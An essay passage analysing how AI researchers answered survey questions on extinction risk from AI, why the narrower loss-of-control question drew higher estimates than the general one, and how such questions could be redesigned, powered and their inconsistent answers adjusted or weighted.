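In other surveys, changes in wording, context and response format have produced differences far larger than 3 points, which makes it more believable that wording raised the control answers. Reversals between separate groups have also occurred on other questions. But these surveys don't show whether AI researchers would have given consistent answers to the two extinction questions if they had seen both.

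## How should such questions be asked and their answers used?

People who quote the survey usually want one number for the overall risk from AI. AI Impacts applies the subset rule to the three versions of the extinction question and gets a floor of 5%, but applying the same rule to the control answers alone gives a floor of 10%.

However, when other researchers estimated the total risk directly, fewer than half answered 10% or more. Inferring a broader risk from a narrower one therefore gives the number people would have to accept to be consistent, which may differ from the number they would give if asked directly.

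The 5% figure still holds because it doesn't depend on this step. The general question had a median of 5% on its own, and no other version had a lower one. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, according to Grace and colleagues. Only the control question supports a floor of 10%, and it no longer does if enough respondents took loss of control as given.

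Reporting 5% for AI in general and 10% for loss of control as separate findings would be a mistake, because subtracting the second from the first would leave minus 5% for every other cause. The two medians also don't show that researchers worry twice as much about losing control, because medians exaggerate the gap.

### What critics said about the wording

Some researchers objected to the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading them. He pointed out that respondents had to assume for some questions that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and he thought almost any answer to these could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took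 part and regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and left unclear what the AI could do and when.

Dietterich's first objection applies only to the five-outcome question, because the extinction questions don't contain the assumption he objected to. In 2023 the five-outcome question had the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption can't explain the higher answers to the others. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and the reversal gives that doubt some support. Someone who had added up the probabilities of the different routes to extinction could not have given one route a higher probability than the total.

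Van Erven's objection is harder to act on. The control question loosely names a mechanism, and it got higher answers. A more specific question might be clearer, but it could also change the answers, so a survey that names mechanisms should also ask for the total probability.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. In its FAQ, AI Impacts adds that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future, and that guesses from many fairly well-informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guesses. It also says that the answers are rough estimates, which should lead to more dedicated analysis instead of action on the exact numbers. Dietterich also wants researchers to analyze each risk carefully, so the two sides are close on this point. The reply gives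 a good reason to ask whether many researchers take the risk seriously, but not to rely on the difference between 5% and 10%.

Another worry about precision is that people might write 5% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts answers that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels they should enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. That argument addresses rounding, but not respondents who write 5% to mean "unlikely".

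### An experiment to separate the explanations

A new survey could find out why the control question gets higher answers by adding three more versions. All five would end with the same words about extinction or disempowerment:

| Version | What comes before the outcome |
|---|---|
| General question | "future AI advances" |
| Control question | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" |
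| Padded question | "further advances in the field of artificial intelligence" |
| Any-reason question | "future AI advances, for any reason, including loss of human control" |
| Conditional question | "Suppose humans prove unable to control future advanced AI systems. What probability would you then put on this" |

The padded question describes its cause in as many words as the control question, but that cause is no more specific than the one in the general question. The any-reason question mentions loss of control without narrowing the event.

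Each person would start with one of the five versions, chosen at random. After some unrelated questions, people who started with the general question would get the control question, and everyone else would get the general question. The first answers would allow a comparison between random groups, and comparing each person's two answers would show how many people break the subset rule.

The main explanations make different predictions about the first answers:

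| Explanation | Padded question | Any-reason question | Conditional question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Same as general | Between general and control | Above control |
| Unpacking | Same as general | At least as high as control | Above control |
| Conditional reading | Same as general | Same as general | Close to control if most people read it this way |
| Response noise | Above general if longer wording adds noise | About the same as padded | Above control |

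The representativeness prediction about the any-reason question comes from the Linda experiment, in which "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" got a rating between those of the other two descriptions. The unpacking prediction assumes that naming loss of control reminds people of a route they had overlooked. Including all the other routes in the question should then not lower the answer, although it could if people average the routes' probabilities instead of adding them.

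All four explanations allow the conditional question to get higher answers than the control question, because the conditional question excludes the possibility that people stay in control. Its exact mean would still help us judge whether some respondents read the control question conditionally. Suppose the control question would have a mean of 12% if everyone read it as AI Impacts intended. If the conditional question had a mean of 60%, about 15% of respondents would have to read the control question conditionally to produce the 2023 mean of 19.4%. If the conditional question had a mean of only 25%, about 57% would have to do so, which would make the conditional reading a much less plausible explanation.

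The padded question is a weak test of noise because, in Costello and Watts's model, extra noise comes from having more things to check, and a longer phrase doesn't necessarily add more to check. Asking the same people the same question again a few weeks later would measure noise directly. If noise is the cause, many of the people who gave the higher number to the control question the first time should not do so again.

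The second answers are harder to interpret, because anyone who notices that one event contains the other can correct their answer, whatever caused the original error. It would help to show people both answers at the end, point out any reversal, and let them change either number. Those who had answered the control question assuming that loss of control happens could explain why they were keeping both answers. The others would show whether they preferred to raise the general answer or lower the control answer.

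Researchers who only need a consistent estimate could more simply ask for the total risk first and then ask what share of it comes from loss of control. Someone who answers 8% and then 75% has put the risk through loss of control at 6%. Since the share can't exceed 100%, this risk can't be larger than the total. The list of causes would still affect the answers, because people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see.

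### How many people would it take?

A survey's *power* is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a difference between two means, the number of people each version needs is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the power from 50% to 80%. The difference across the two surveys combined was 3.5 points, and the standard deviations in 2023 averaged 24.5. Each version would therefore need about 770 answers, or 800 to allow for people who skip the question.

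| Difference to detect | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 3.5 points between means | about 800 |
| 47% against 51.4% answering 10% or more | about 2,000 |
| 1.75 points between means | about 3,100 |

The second row shows why the shares gave weaker evidence than the means. Even the 2023 survey had only about a 45% chance of detecting that difference in shares, compared with about an 84% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference in means.

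With 149 and 162 answers, the 2022 survey was far too small to reliably detect a 3.5-point difference in means. Its chance of detecting one was about one in four. Only a gap of at least 5.4 points would have been statistically significant, so any significant result would have exaggerated a true difference of 3.5 points.

Five versions with 800 people each would need 4,000 respondents, more than the 2,778 who answered the whole 2023 survey. AI Impacts could run three versions at that response rate, and the general, control and any-reason questions would be a good choice. Comparing them could show whether mentioning loss of control is enough to raise the answers. It probably couldn't separate representativeness from unpacking, because the any-reason answers might be only a percentage point or two below the control answers.

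Asking each person both questions and comparing their answers requires far fewer people, because differences between optimists and pessimists largely cancel. If the two answers were correlated at 0.8, about 155 people in total would be enough to detect an average difference of 3.5 points. But this design would only test whether the reversal persists when people see both questions.

### Making inconsistent answers consistent

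An analyst can also adjust answers after a survey. One common method makes the answers obey the rules of probability while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible. If someone answered 5% to the general question and 10% to the control question, both answers would become 7.5%. Each answer moves 2.5 points, so the sum of squares is 12.5, compared with 25 if only one answer moved the whole 5 points.

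The adjusted pair is more accurate overall, whatever happens. The *Brier score* measures a forecast's error as the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. These are the combined scores for the two forecasts, with lower scores being better:

| Outcome | 5% and 10% | 7.5% and 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0125 | 0.0113 |
| Catastrophe through loss of control | 1.7125 | 1.7113 |
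| Catastrophe from AI by another route | 0.9125 | 0.8613 |

Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007) prove a general theorem of this kind in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. It links the consistency of a set of forecasts to there being no rival set that would score better in every case. The theorem covers all *proper* scoring rules, under which people expect their best score when they state what they believe. The guarantee applies to the total score, not to each forecast. For example, if no catastrophe happens, the general forecast scores worse after moving from 5% to 7.5%.

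The improvement can be substantial when people judge many related events. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues used five sets of forecasts about shares, the economy, basketball games, and house prices and pollution. Each person had judged 34 events, 24 of them combinations such as "A and B" or "A or B". Adjusting each person's answers separately lowered the average Brier score by 9% to 19%. Adjusting everyone's answers together gave scores 3% to 14% lower than simple averaging. Inconsistent answers were common in these forecasts, as they were in an earlier study of weather forecasts by students. In that study, *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues found that no student gave consistent answers.

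One can apply the same method to the survey's group averages, weighting each by its number of respondents. For 2023, this would change both the general mean of 16.2% and the control mean of 19.4% to 17.3%, and leave the 100-year mean at 14.4%. The new means satisfy the subset rule, but only by leaving no probability for misuse or any other cause. This happens whenever the narrower of two such questions gets the higher number, because the nearest consistent pair of numbers is always an equal pair. The method finds the smallest possible correction, which is unlikely to match the answers researchers would give after thinking about the questions.

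*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) distinguishes between correcting each person's answers before combining them, combining them and then correcting the result, and doing both in one step. Correcting each person's answers first is impossible with AI Impacts' extinction data, because each respondent answered only one extinction question.

### Giving consistent people more weight

Another approach gives more weight to people whose answers are more consistent. Chris Karvetski and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), combined this weighting with adjustment and improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalyzed the data with a different measure of error and tested only how much weighting helped after the answers had been adjusted. It reduced the error by up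 to 21.4%.

In those experiments, 58 students judged related statements on 60 topics. For example, they gave the probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two. A student who answers 50% to all three breaks this rule badly and gets little weight, so the method can also reduce the influence of people who use "50" to mean that they don't know.

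Weighting people's answers by their consistency helped more when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when they were together. Collins and colleagues suggest that someone who knows the answer will be consistent either way, while someone who is guessing will forget their earlier guess if the statements are far apart. This is another reason to separate related questions about extinction. But consistency on other topics was much less useful, and strong weighting sometimes made the result worse, because a confident person can be consistently wrong.

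*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* describes a much larger test of the method, using nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than adjustment alone.

Still, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) note in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that most studies had found only weak links between consistency and accuracy, although superforecasters did at least as well as other people on tests of consistency. All the measured gains come from questions with known answers. A researcher who answers 0% to both extinction questions is perfectly consistent, and so is one who answers 90% to the broader question and 80% to the narrower one. Weighting by consistency would treat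 them equally, even though they disagree widely about the probability of extinction.

To use this method, AI Impacts would need at least two logically related answers from each person. Pairing the five-outcome question with an extinction question wouldn't be good enough, because the method could give less weight to people whose answers are reasonably defensible. Asking everyone about the total risk, the risk through loss of control and the risk within 100 years would be better, though it would make the questionnaire slightly longer.

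### What to report

A report of a median should include the exact wording of the question, the year, and the number of people who answered. It should also include the mean and the share of respondents above one or more thresholds, because a median alone can exaggerate or hide a difference. Grace and colleagues already do some of this. They report in their abstract that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. A similar summary of the three extinction questions in 2023 would give medians of 5% or 10%, means between 14% and 19%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents answering 10% or more.

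Confidence intervals would show readers how much chance could have moved each figure. When a report compares two versions of a question, it should give an interval for the difference between their figures. These intervals cover only sampling error, so the report also has to show the range of figures across wordings next to them.

Anyone with room for only one figure should use the median from the general question, because that question is directly about the overall risk. For 2023, that figure is 5%, and it should come with a note that the median for a narrower question was 10%.
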